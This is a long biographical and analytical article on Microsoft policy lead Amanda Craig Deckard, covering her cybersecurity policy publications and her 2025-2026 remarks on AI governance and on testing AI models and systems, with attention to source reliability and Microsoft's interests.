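# Amanda Craig Deckard: career in cybersecurity policy and AI governance at Microsoft

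## Education, posts and dates in staff pages and biographies

Amanda Craig Deckard is a lawyer by training who leads public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules for artificial intelligence. She joined Microsoft in 2014 and first worked on cybersecurity policy, later leading the Global Cybersecurity Policy team before she moved to AI. Many of her papers and several of her biographies give her name as Amanda Craig.

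Corporate public policy staff follow proposed laws and technical standards, explain them inside the company, and put the company's views to governments. According to her Microsoft staff page, Amanda Craig Deckard's team works toward AI policies that are "effective and interoperable". Interoperable rules may differ from country to country, but a company can follow all of them without building a separate process for each.

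Most of the public facts about her career come from short biographies, which are less independent of each other than their number suggests. The World Economic Forum's *Amanda Craig*, the OECD's *Amanda Craig* and *Amanda Craig Deckard* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, share whole sentences. All three include the words "our customers", so someone at Microsoft evidently wrote the text and the organisations copied it. Where they agree, they therefore count as one source. Her own account comes mainly from a June 2025 podcast interview, and two articles from the same year come from the university where she studied law.

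### The Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft set up the office in 2019. It grew out of the Aether Committee, a group of in-house advisers on AI ethics that Microsoft president Brad Smith and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research founded in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website, the committee helped form the office and then handed over several jobs to it, including the review of sensitive uses of AI.

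Natasha Crampton, previously the committee's chief counsel, runs the office. She became Microsoft's first Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2019, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's conference biography, *Natasha Crampton*. The UN Global Compact's biography, also titled *Natasha Crampton*, credits her with establishing the office, which is compatible with Horvitz's account that the committee helped establish it. She signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) as Chief Responsible AI Officer, so she still held the post that year.

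A training unit that Microsoft publishes for other organisations divides the office's work into four functions: writing company-wide rules, preparing employees and customers to follow them, reviewing individual cases that might do serious harm, and public policy. Craig Deckard's part of the office is public policy, which helps to shape laws, norms and standards outside the company.

The internal rules are in the Responsible AI Standard. In January 2021, Microsoft (2021) reported that ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams had tried the first version, which it issued internally in the autumn of 2019. The teams liked the examples but struggled with the open-ended questions and asked for concrete requirements. Microsoft responded with a second version that tied specific requirements to each goal, updated the Standard in 2022, and rebuilt it in the year to mid-2026. The rebuilt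 Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular situations, such as those involving AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

Case review works by referral. A team must report a planned use of AI to the office if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of three things:

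- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights.

The office sorts and reviews the reports. When no earlier case offers guidance, reviewers consider the new one from scratch. Some reviews end in refusal, as in 2018, when the Aether Committee still ran the process and Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. The company processed a little over 200 cases between July 2019 and January 2021. By mid-2026 Microsoft put the total since 2019 at more than 1,900, with over 450 in the previous twelve months. These figures count submissions, so they don't show how often the office blocked a project.

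Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team, rather than the office, makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel matters. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings.

Craig Deckard explained the office's design to Kathleen Sullivan of Microsoft Research in an interview for the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. She said the same group was meant to define policy and work out how to put it into practice. Research colleagues provide the grounding, and engineers help build the processes and tools that apply a rule at scale. In her introduction, Sullivan said the public policy team also works with engineers and researchers, and that what it learns from them informs Microsoft's positions on AI laws and standards. Companies have an interest in describing their lobbying and engineering as closely connected, and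 no outside account of how the team works is available for comparison.

The biographies of other policy staff suggest what the work involves day to day. Hector de Rivoire, a director of public policy in the office, works on safety and security risks from advanced AI, according to the OECD's *Hector de Rivoire*. The OECD's *William Bartholomew* describes a second director, who concentrates on standards and open-source software. CPDP's *Anahita Valakche*, a biography from a data protection conference, lists Valakche in the Responsible AI Public Policy team itself and gives the European Union as her specialism. It mentions Microsoft's compliance with the EU's AI Act and its part in the code of practice for general-purpose models.

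Some of Microsoft's recent work is clearly of this type. The company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while it rebuilt the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), it also joined an OECD-led task force that wrote a new version of an international reporting framework for AI developers. But the company doesn't credit either project to Craig Deckard or her team by name.

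Deckard leads a team in an office that Crampton heads, but none of the biographies names the person she reports to.

### Education and work before Microsoft

Craig Deckard studied journalism and international studies as an undergraduate at Northwestern University. She also holds an Oxford master's degree in refugee and forced migration studies, and she earned her law degree, a JD, at Indiana University. Her staff page shortens the subject of the master's to "Forced Migration". Only the JD has a date, 2014, which comes from *Finding new ways to help diminish cybersecurity threats*, a newspaper column by the law school's dean, Christiana Ochoa. The column is datable from its text to March 2025.

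Her own account helps explain her choice of subjects. She told Sullivan that her path into technology had been "circuitous" and that for a long time she had expected to become a journalist. She said she had studied forced migration and had worked in a state trial court in Indiana and for a legal service provider in India. Neither job appears in her biographies. She named no employer or year for either, and she offered them as a sample of her background, so the order in which she mentioned them doesn't show which came first. An early conference biography includes an invitation to ask her about living in Egypt, but gives no dates or reason for her time there.

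The biographies give a different, more technology-focused list. They agree that before Microsoft she worked on technology law and policy at Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research, at the US State Department's Office of Cyber Affairs, and at Google. She also held a fellowship named after Eric T. Werner, which her staff page describes as a cybersecurity policy exchange programme in China. Again, the sources give no dates, and they also omit her job titles.

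Practice Source's *Students in nation's first cybersecurity law program provide legal advice*, a repost of a 2025 Indiana University News article, reports that Deckard secured a position at Microsoft "upon graduation", without first working at a law firm as most law graduates do. Ochoa's column and Deckard's own statement that she joined Microsoft in 2014 are consistent with this. If she did go straight to Microsoft, her work at the research centre, the State Department and Google all came before or during law school, and some of it was probably student or short-term work. The biographies do not describe it that way, and a reader who saw only the list of organisations could easily assume a longer career than the dates allow.

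The biographies differ on whether her fellowship was part of her job at Google. In the OECD and IAPP versions, she worked at Google "as a fellow" of the Werner programme, which suggests that Google hosted the fellowship. The World Economic Forum's version has "and as a fellow", which makes the two separate. Microsoft's staff page mentions the fellowship in its own sentence and places it in China. The OECD, IAPP and Forum texts are otherwise almost identical, so the most likely explanation is that "and" was left out of one copy and the error was then copied. The staff page is the more reliable source on this point.

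In the Indiana University News article, she said law school gave her the "substantive knowledge and skills necessary to navigate this path" and called its range of courses in privacy, cybersecurity, digital intellectual property and technology policy "foundational". She gave more weight to her experience outside the classroom, saying the "real differentiators" were the chances to work with professors on their own research questions and to practise leadership by starting new initiatives. The only professor she named was Fred Cate, the founding director of the cybersecurity research centre where she worked. Ochoa's column has the same thoughts in slightly different words (the skills are "essential for navigating this path") but omits the passage about Cate, so the university's fuller version is the better one to quote. Both articles were part of a publicity drive for the cybersecurity programme,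 so praise is to be expected, but the detail about research with faculty is specific enough to be useful.

### Titles at Microsoft

Her most junior recorded title at Microsoft is Senior Cybersecurity Strategist. InfoconDB's *Amanda Craig*, an entry in a database of security conferences, gives this title and lists her on the Global Security Strategy and Diplomacy team in the company's Trustworthy Computing group. She was then working on cloud security, cyber risk management and the disclosure of software flaws, and co-chaired a working group on disclosure in a process convened by the US Commerce Department. The entry is undated, but it lists two Microsoft publications by her and a later biography lists three, which supports treating the entry as the earliest.

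By January 2021 she was Director, Cybersecurity Policy, according to the opening slide of *National Cybersecurity Policy, Strategy, and Implementation* (Craig, 2021), a set of training slides on how governments can build a national cybersecurity strategy. Her unit was then part of a Digital Diplomacy team, whose other branches were Defending Democracy and Digital Peace. The later biographies place the Global Cybersecurity Policy team in the Customer Security and Trust division. They don't describe how Digital Diplomacy was related to that division, but it may have been part of it.

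INSA's *Amanda Craig*, a biography from an American intelligence and national security association, lists her as Senior Director of Cybersecurity Policy and head of the Global Cybersecurity Policy team. It also lists her as a member of the executive committee of the IT Sector Coordinating Council, through which American technology companies work with the government on protecting critical infrastructure. This page is also undated, but the higher title suggests that it is later than the January 2021 slides. The team's remit already included artificial intelligence, alongside cloud computing, connected devices, supply chains and incident response, so AI was part of her job before she changed offices.

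The date she changed offices is unclear. Her last dated cybersecurity title is on the January 2021 slides, and her first dated AI title, Senior Director in the Office of Responsible AI, is in Ochoa's March 2025 column. Two clues suggest she may have moved by 2023.

The first clue is Partnership on AI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, which announced a new Policy Steering Committee in the autumn of 2023. The partnership is a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups. The announcement lists Craig Deckard as a committee member, with her Office of Responsible AI title. But the list also includes a partner at A&O Shearman, a law firm formed in 2024, so somebody revised it after publication and may have added her name or changed her title then. The other clue comes from Craig Deckard, who told Sullivan that in 2023 "we" began to study how other fields govern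 risky technologies and brought experts together for a workshop. By "we" she may have meant herself and her team, or just Microsoft.

Her present title is also uncertain. The staff page captured in September 2026 lists her as Senior Director, Office of Responsible AI, while the World Economic Forum's page captured in May 2026 lists her as General Manager, Responsible AI Public Policy. Neither page shows when it was last edited, so the staff page's text may be older despite its later capture. The OECD page still listed her as Senior Director in January 2026. The most recent title with a firm date is senior director of public policy, which Sullivan used in June 2025. A general manager usually outranks a senior director in large companies, so she may have been promoted after June 2025 without the staff page being updated, but that is a guess without a dated announcement. The pages consistently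 describe her as leading the public policy team.

### Seats on outside bodies

Her staff page lists two outside appointments, and the host organisations confirm both. One is on the Policy Steering Committee, which advises the Partnership on AI on its governance work. The partnership deliberately chose members who were likely to disagree, drawing them from companies such as Apple and IBM, universities, and advocacy groups including the Center for Democracy & Technology. It announced the committee shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023.

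The other seat is on the Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, where she is a member for business. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, the group compares the leading frameworks for managing AI risk and looks for ways to make them consistent. It has also worked on guidance for companies on due diligence, which means identifying harms connected with their AI systems, preventing them where possible, and remedying those that occur. This work is close to the aim Microsoft sets for her own team, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells in many countries. In 2025 she spoke at the IAPP's European data protection congress, in a session on who is responsible for what when several companies contribute to a high-risk AI system.

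## Publications and projects in cybersecurity policy

Craig Deckard, then publishing as Amanda Craig, and her co-authors presented their own views in a 2015 law journal article. In her Microsoft papers, she set out the company's recommendations to governments. She also helped lead a US government project on software flaws, and companies, researchers and civil liberties groups jointly produced its report.

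### Proactive Cybersecurity

Craig, Shackelford and Hiller (2015) published *Proactive Cybersecurity* in the American Business Law Journal. Craig, the first author, already worked at Microsoft, and the article includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's. Scott Shackelford taught business law at Indiana University and Janine Hiller at Virginia Tech. Craig and Shackelford had written together the year before about the role of governments in running the internet.

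Proactive cybersecurity means looking for attackers, studying them and making their work harder, instead of just relying on a firewall. Milder measures include security audits, network traffic analysis and sharing information about threats. A company can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records what intruders do. The most aggressive measure is "hacking back", in which the victim enters or disables the attacker's computer. Craig and colleagues thought hacking back received too much attention, given that it was only one part of the field.

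The main legal limit is roughly the edge of a company's own network. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, so a company that breaks into a thief's server to recover its files may commit an offence. Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, argued that owners of stolen data have the authority to retrieve it. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that the Act protects the owner of the computer, regardless of who owns the data on it. The article treats this dispute as unresolved. Honeypots seem to be lawful under the Act because they don't enter anyone else's network, though the information they collect can raise other legal questions.

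Every G8 country (the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom) had a law against unauthorised access, but the details differed. German and Italian law covered only systems or data with some security protection. A British court convicted a man who had run small tests on a charity website after the 2004 tsunami because he suspected the site was fraudulent. Even so, the paper suggested that British courts might treat a company recovering its own data more leniently than American courts would, partly because British sentencing gives more weight to provocation. Outside the G8, Singapore let a minister direct named organisations to counter threats to critical infrastructure and gave them immunity from prosecution.

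The authors reviewed 27 products from 22 firms as of October 2014 to find out what companies were selling. Auditing was the most common offering, at 96%, and more than three-quarters offered data mining, analytics and detection systems. Only 38% offered staff training, and very few offered honeypots. The authors describe these percentages as shares of firms, but they appear to be shares of products, since 26 out of 27 is 96%.

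The four case studies were CrowdStrike, FireEye, Hexis Cyber Solutions and MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. All four announced new programmes in 2013 and distanced themselves from hacking back. They promised to detect intruders early, learn their methods and share the findings. MITRE's approach used the "kill chain", a Lockheed Martin model that divides an intrusion into seven stages, from choosing a target to stealing the data. Blocking any one stage stops the attack. Knowledge of an attacker's methods is more useful to defenders than a list of known malware, because attackers can easily disguise malware but find it much harder to change their methods.

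The evidence for all this came from the firms' publicity and press coverage. The authors chose these sources on the grounds that publicity helps shape what society and the police accept, but this material can't show whether the products worked and is a poor guide to what victims do in private. The article itself cites a survey in which 36% of 180 companies had engaged in retaliatory hacking at least once.

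Craig and colleagues concluded that the law was "hopelessly outdated" and that policymakers should spend less time on hacking back and more on spreading good security practice. They favoured "polycentric" governance, in which many public and private bodies make overlapping rules. Their model was the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines that the US standards agency NIST developed with industry in 2014. They also wanted companies to form partnerships for sharing intelligence. They noted that small groups share more because their members trust each other, but acknowledged that a group dominated by American firms could antagonise other countries. They warned managers that common industry practice might become the legal standard of care, and that a company that ignored it could then be negligent after a breach.

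### Cloud policy and assurance

The preference for standards developed with industry reappears in the first of her Microsoft papers. Craig and Nicholas (2015), in *Transforming Government*, advised governments on moving their data and services to the cloud, which means renting computing from a provider's data centres. She wrote it with Paul Nicholas, and ten other people contributed. The recommendations are explicitly Microsoft's, drawn from its work with governments and illustrated with national examples. Six principles organise them:

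- innovative: agencies should consider cloud services first when they buy technology;
- flexible: central government should set a security baseline and let each agency choose the type of cloud that suits it;
- data-aware: agencies should sort data by the harm that a leak, tampering or loss of access would cause;
- risk-based: agencies should compare the risks of the cloud with those of the systems they already run;
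- standards-based: governments should accept international certificates for common risks and write their own requirements only for unusual ones;
- transparent: governments should consult providers and others on the requirements, and assess services by clear criteria.

The companion paper, Microsoft's *Transforming Government: A Cloud Assurance Program Guide*, followed in June 2016. InfoconDB credits Craig as a co-author. A cloud assurance programme is a government's process for checking that a cloud service is secure enough for its intended use. The guide covers how a government gains that assurance, how it can build on its existing IT policies and global practice, and how agencies then buy and integrate the services.

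The British system that Craig and Nicholas described in 2015 shows how such a programme works. For example, a department might want to switch to a cloud service for its routine letters to licence applicants.

1. The department classifies the letters. Britain had cut its security levels from six to three in 2014: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Routine letters are Official, because a leak could do damage but they don't attract especially capable attackers.
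2. It checks the baseline of security controls for Official data. It may add more if it is storing a very large number of letters together, or if errors and outages would be unusually harmful.
3. It searches the government's Digital Marketplace for a service with accreditation at the right level. The accreditation relies heavily on ISO 27001, an international security standard, and the department can reuse it without repeating the whole assessment.
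4. It compares the remaining risks with those of its present servers. It decides which to reduce, which to transfer by contract and which to accept, and records the reasons.
5. It approves the move if the remaining risk is tolerable, and reviews the decision as the technology and threats change.

Secret files would fail at the third step unless the provider was accredited for that level. But about 90% of the British government's data could be marked Official, so the simpler system opened most of it to a wide range of suppliers.

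Governments disagree about who should make these decisions. Australia had required its attorney-general's department to approve any transfer of data abroad, but in 2014 it let individual departments decide. Britain's later guidance lists 14 security principles and lets each organisation decide which ones matter for its purposes, according to *First Movers in Cloud Accreditation* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The United States has a central programme, FedRAMP. In *FedRAMP High Trust Is Cloud Security Validated* (2016), Microsoft announced that its government cloud had received provisional approval at the programme's High level.

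Microsoft had a commercial interest in this advice. The paper's success stories from Mexico, Estonia and London all involve customers or pilots of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Craig and Nicholas also wrote that Microsoft held more certifications than any other cloud provider of its size. A rule that accepts existing certificates would therefore benefit the company. But the argument has some outside support. The European standards body ETSI had reported in 2013 that good, mature standards for cloud security already existed, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had found that security measures cost less at large scale.

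### Security baselines

INSA also credits Craig as an author of Microsoft's *Risk Management for Cybersecurity*, a paper on security baselines, the minimum security that governments should require of critical services such as power and health care. Microsoft's undated summary mentions the NIS Directive, a cybersecurity law that the EU adopted in 2016, so the paper probably dates from about then or later. Microsoft mainly asks policymakers for baselines that focus on outcomes. It also asks them to draft baselines openly and revise them, to improve the understanding of risk within and between organisations, and to reuse existing good practice.

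A regulator worried about malicious software, for example, could write either of these rules:

- Prescribed control: "Install antivirus software on every server, update its signatures daily and run a full scan every week."
- Outcome: "Detect malicious software on servers and contain it before it interrupts the service or exposes customer data."

Signatures are records of known malware. The security firms in *Proactive Cybersecurity* marketed their services by arguing that attackers can evade signatures, so a company could obey the first rule and still miss a serious attack. The second rule lets it switch to a better method without waiting for the regulator. Rules based on outcomes also suit different kinds of organisation, since a bank and a hospital can reach the same goal in different ways. Craig and Nicholas had similarly argued that cloud providers design their systems differently, so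 a rule that specifies one method may exclude an equally secure design.

Prescribed controls are much easier to check, though. An auditor can confirm compliance with the first rule from installation records and scan logs. Under the second, the auditor has to judge whether the company's detection is good enough, and a year without a known incident proves little because an intrusion may have gone unnoticed. A small supplier may also prefer to be told exactly what to do. Large vendors have engineers to design alternatives and compliance staff to defend them, so flexible rules are more useful to a company like Microsoft than to its smaller competitors.

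In 2015, Craig and Nicholas proposed that governments, providers and auditors agree in advance on what evidence is acceptable, what steps the assessor follows and how far a provider may depart from the baseline. This would partly solve the auditing problem by making audits more consistent, but the more detailed the agreed evidence becomes, the more the audit turns back into a checklist.

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2013) compared US federal rules, which regulated organisations help to shape, with state laws that set specific standards without industry input, and found that a blend worked better than either alone. The comparison is partly about who writes the rules, so it only indirectly supports combining required outcomes with specific controls. A regulator could put the outcome in law and publish an optional checklist for organisations that want certainty.

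Microsoft's *Secure and reliable cloud*, a company position rather than a paper under Craig's name, makes a similar argument. It recommends that governments set minimum security goals for common risks and let each regulated sector add a few of its own. Complaints about overlapping rules have continued. ISA (2025), an American industry group that lobbies on cybersecurity, reported that its AI-driven analysis had found duplication in 76% of US cyber regulations.

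### Vulnerability disclosure

Craig's best-documented work outside Microsoft concerned coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinating body. The vendor investigates, keeps the finder informed and prepares a fix, and the two then publish the details together. The finder normally stays silent until a fix or workaround exists, as long as the vendor responds and there is no sign that attackers are already using the flaw.

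In September 2015, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, began an open process on vulnerability disclosure. Craig co-chaired its awareness and adoption group, as did a representative of the security company Rapid7, according to Rapid7 (2016). According to a draft from that December, NTIA (2015), good practices and international standards existed, but few organisations followed them. Early ideas in NTIA's *Adoption and Awareness Working Group Notes* (2015) included persuading insurers to require a disclosure process. The group first surveyed both the people who report vulnerabilities and the organisations that receive the reports to learn how they behaved in practice, as Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016) explained.

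The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group published the results in December 2016 in *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, with answers from 414 security researchers and 285 technology providers and operators. About 92% of the researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Problems usually began when communication failed. Although 95% expected the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, only 58% had received such a notice, and more than a quarter had gone public after a vendor missed a deadline. Far more researchers expected regular communication (70%) than payment (15%), despite the publicity around "bug bounties", or rewards for finding flaws.

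Fear of the law was another obstacle, a problem that also appears in Craig's journal article. Sixty per cent of the researchers worried about legal action if they reported a flaw. Laws against unauthorised access can apply to well-meaning testers as well as criminals, as the British charity case had shown.

On the vendor side, the group divided organisations into "more mature" and "less mature" categories. Three-quarters of the more mature organisations had examined their own practices, but only about two in five had looked at the international standards. Only a third of all respondents considered or required disclosure procedures at their suppliers. The gap between the two categories is partly a result of the method, because the group sorted organisations using their answers about disclosure practices.

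The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group recommended better communication, a fallback for when it fails, and clearer legal protection for researchers. The group acknowledged that it had recruited people through social media, personal contacts and trade associations, so most respondents probably knew the subject already. The report cites a much bleaker figure from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes: 94% of the world's 2,000 largest public companies had no established channel for outside reports. The answers to one question were also confusing, because a majority of researchers described their dealings with vendors as mostly productive and a majority also described them as mostly frustrating.

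The report lists Microsoft as a contributor but doesn't name Craig, and it includes a caveat that individual contributors may not agree with everything in it, so her role as co-chair doesn't show which findings or recommendations were hers. According to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*, participants released two other documents on the same day: a template for organisations starting a disclosure policy, and guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors at once.

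### Industry council and government training

Craig sat on the executive committee of the IT Sector Coordinating Council. Companies in each critical infrastructure sector run a council like this one, which works with a matching group of government agencies. INSA doesn't describe her work on the council. The council's positions represent its members jointly, so they are weak evidence of her own views.

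Her January 2021 training slides for governments, by contrast, are signed work on Microsoft's behalf, like the 2015 cloud paper.

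## Interviews on AI governance and testing

Craig Deckard's most detailed public statements about AI are two interviews with Kathleen Sullivan, which Microsoft Research released on 23 June and 21 July 2025. They open and close a five-part podcast series about what AI companies and policymakers can learn from how other fields test risky technologies. In the other three episodes, Sullivan talks to outside academics and Microsoft staff.

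### Two studies of other fields

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, many people proposed global bodies for AI modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power or climate science. Microsoft invited experts on these institutions to a one-day workshop at its Redmond campus that October. The experts then wrote chapters for *Global Governance*, a book that Microsoft released in May 2024.

Microsoft concluded that it was less useful to ask which institution AI should copy than to ask what work the institutions do. It identified four functions and argued that AI needs all of them:

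- managing global risks, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it checks countries' declarations of nuclear material;
- setting common standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does;
- building scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does;
- widening access to resources, as the physics laboratory CERN does with equipment that its member states pay for jointly.

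Craig Deckard told Sullivan the same thing about the functions, but added that each institution arose in particular historical circumstances and doesn't translate exactly to AI. Her part in writing the book is unknown. Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton signed the foreword, and the acknowledgements thank only the outside experts.

Microsoft then discussed the book at roundtables around the world, where participants kept asking why it had left out medicines and cybersecurity. According to Craig Deckard, those questions and a wish to study a narrower problem in more depth helped prompt a second study. The team chose testing because policymakers were already focusing on it as a way to build trust. Through its reading, the team identified genome editing as another field to include. It found nanoscience while looking for other general-purpose technologies, which have uses in many fields and risks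 that depend heavily on the use.

The second workshop took place in December 2024. According to Microsoft Research's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, the Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts from eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft published a case study of each field. Stewart Baker wrote the cybersecurity case study. In 2015, Craig and her co-authors had discussed his argument for retrieving stolen data.

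The workshop began with a discussion of how each field defines risk and where it can set a threshold. Experts from "vertical" fields, which have a fairly specific use, answered quickly, but those from genome editing and nanoscience couldn't because the answer depended on the application. Craig Deckard's team met the next day to discuss which field AI should follow. She had expected one of them to provide at least part of the answer, but nobody could pick one. "None are really applying perfectly for us," she said. AI is like genome editing in its range of uses and like cybersecurity in being intangible, but robots may one day need the kind of physical testing that aircraft get.

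### Three questions about testing

In the second interview, Craig Deckard gave Sullivan three questions for comparing the ways in which different fields test:

1. What are the tests for? They can decide whether a product goes on sale, as drug trials do, or help people to understand a changing risk. Microsoft's summary of the workshop puts bank stress tests, which simulate a financial crisis, mainly in the second group.
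2. Does the emphasis fall on pre-deployment testing or post-deployment monitoring? The first happens before release, and the second once people are using the technology.
3. How rigid are the rules? A regulator can prescribe the same tests for every product or let them vary with the use.

The second question surprised her most, because it made her see her old field differently. She compared software security with medicines.

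In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, described the process to Sullivan in another episode. The company usually gives the drug to healthy people first, to look for toxic effects. It then studies patients with the disease, and finally runs large randomised trials to test whether the drug works. The trials also help establish the right dose and the best way to take the drug. Carpenter calls the FDA a "veto player" because it controls entry to the market.

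A drug company has a strong incentive to finish the trials before approval and a much weaker one to study the drug afterwards. Craig Deckard said that follow-up monitoring and testing don't always happen, even where the law requires them. Experts had told her that incentives and regulators' limited resources were among the reasons.

Software has had less testing before release and relies more on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties. Craig Deckard had worked on these disclosure practices for years, but said she hadn't considered why they became so important. She suggested they "perhaps" developed as they did because testing before release was weaker. On this view, money and effort go to whichever stage a field emphasises, and the other stage suffers.

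Her explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that a software company can send out a fix within days, while a doctor can't take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. Late checks are therefore more useful for software, whatever the incentives. AI resembles both cases, because a company can change a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

Monitoring of software after release also has gaps. Good norms among researchers don't help much if nobody at the company receives their warnings, and the HackerOne figure in the 2016 disclosure report suggests this was common.

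### Models and the systems built from them

Craig Deckard said that most attention so far had gone to model-level evaluation, which tests an AI model by itself. She wants more system-level evaluation, which tests the finished product in the setting where people use it. She thinks good practice for this is even less developed.

Her main example was nanotechnology. The physicist and materials scientist Jennifer Dionne wrote a case study for Microsoft that compares the use of nanotechnology in chemicals, consumer electronics, medicines and construction. Both the risk and how the particles are delivered vary between these uses.

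Suppose manufacturers seal a particle inside a phone, mix it into cement and put it in an injected drug. A laboratory test could show whether the particle damages human cells, but not how much dust a builder inhales when cutting the cement or how quickly a patient's body clears the drug.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital that uses one language model both to draft newsletters and to sort emergency patients by urgency. A model-level test can measure how often the model gets medical facts wrong. For the sorting tool, the hospital also needs to know whether the model receives the right records and whether nurses notice its mistakes. Testing the newsletter tool as thoroughly would waste money.

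Craig Deckard acknowledged that testing each use separately seems to take longer, but she thought it might save some effort because testers understand the risk better when they can see the setting. She gave no figures for either effect. She concluded that AI "certainly" needs both levels of evaluation, partly because reliable system tests would let more organisations adopt AI for high-risk work.

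Testing in context can still be very strict. A gene-edited therapy needs a medicines regulator's approval before it goes on sale, even though genome editing is a general-purpose technology. Craig Deckard's comparison is a good reason to test AI applications as well as models, but it doesn't settle whether the tests should be compulsory. A government could accept everything she says about context and still require approval for each dangerous use of AI.

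### What makes a test useful

Craig Deckard said the other fields showed a need for progress in rigour, standardisation and interpretability.

- **Rigour** means defining a risk and measuring it in a scientifically valid way. "Unsafe" is too vague to measure, but testers can count how often the tool puts a patient who needs immediate treatment in a slower queue.
- **Standardisation** means using an accepted method and reporting the results in an accepted form. Two laboratories should be able to run the test and compare their findings.
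- **Interpretability** means that people can understand the results and use them in decisions. The hospital needs to know, for example, that a low error rate among adults may not apply to children. AI researchers usually use this word for the study of a model's internal workings, but she is talking about test results.

Craig Deckard expected standardisation to speed up progress most. Many organisations lack the resources to design their own tests, but they could use a method that others have developed. She and Nicholas had made a similar argument in 2015 for letting governments reuse cloud security certificates.

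Formal international standards take time, so she suggested building them on work companies have already done together. Her example was the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members wrote an industry specification for recording where digital content comes from and then began turning it into an international standard. She also wanted a flexible framework that could build trust while the science developed.

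Craig Deckard thought governments should take part as partners. She supported the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and an international network of government AI institutes, which she said focused more on models. For applications, she pointed to Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that deploy AI with specialist testers. She also saw room for joint research on AI's long-term effects on society.

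She wanted to study further what companies should tell each other about their tests. A hospital can't judge the sorting tool properly if the model's developer withholds the relevant results, but the hospital may not have the staff to interpret hundreds of pages of them. She hoped to learn from genome editing, nanotechnology and cybersecurity which information is useful at which stage.

She discussed these subjects again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, in what appear to be her latest detailed public remarks on them. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), she said that AI policy tends to get stuck in either broad principles or deep technical detail. She said standards could fill the gap by specifying what model developers, application developers and deployers must each do.

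Her goal for the next two years was a modular set of standards. A standard for hospital AI, for example, could reuse a general one for evaluating models and add only the medical part. She also wanted a common way to measure progress in AI testing, since people had been calling the field "nascent" for years.

Her other appearances at the summit focused less on testing. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reported her remarks on skills shortages and Microsoft's plan to train 20 million Indians in AI by 2030. She also discussed multilingual AI and India's new legislation on AI-generated content at a panel on fair access to AI, which Digital Watch summarised in *Welfare for All Ensuring Equitable AI in the Worlds Democracies*.

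### Dividing a limited budget

Craig Deckard wants both models and systems tested before and after release. But she told Sullivan that resources are finite and that emphasizing both stages equally would be very difficult. She advised being deliberate about what each stage is for, who does the work and how the results are used. She didn't say how to divide the resources or what to cut first.

Her examples suggest a rule, although she doesn't state one. Testing before release matters most when the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and much the same in every setting. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is one example, because monitoring might detect the problem too late. Monitoring should get more of the budget when the harm depends on the setting and the company can correct it quickly, as with a chatbot that books appointments. The rule doesn't remove the hardest choices,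 because the emergency sorting tool needs both testing and monitoring.

Craig Deckard presents neglected follow-up as a possible side effect of concentrating on approval. The evidence from medicines also supports a stronger conclusion. Companies neglect follow-up even where it is compulsory, which suggests that regulators have the most power while they can still keep a product off the market. A policymaker could reasonably decide that AI needs both a strict approval stage and a separate budget for monitoring.

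The two medical experts in the series give this reading some support. Carpenter told Sullivan that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials and probably weaker evidence about which drugs work. He was open to faster approvals based on indirect measures, such as tumour size, if some follow-up was required in return. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, warned that strict testing of medical devices is slow and can cost millions of dollars, which is especially hard on start-ups. He still thought it appropriate for high-risk devices, and said demanding rules could work if the authorities had enough money and staff to enforce them.

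### Microsoft's interest in the answer

Microsoft ran both studies, drew the lessons from them and produced the podcast. The credits for Sullivan and Craig Deckard's series list Craig Deckard as a contributor as well as a guest, and Sullivan, a colleague, mostly agreed with her. The company would have to obey any law on AI testing. Flexible rules would probably cost it less than a mandatory approval stage, and system-level testing could shift some of the work to its customers.

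Microsoft published the case studies under the experts' names and broadcast Carpenter's defence of a powerful regulator, so readers can check the evidence and disagree with the company's interpretation. But Microsoft chose which fields to include and which comparisons to emphasise, and neither interview includes a critic of the company.

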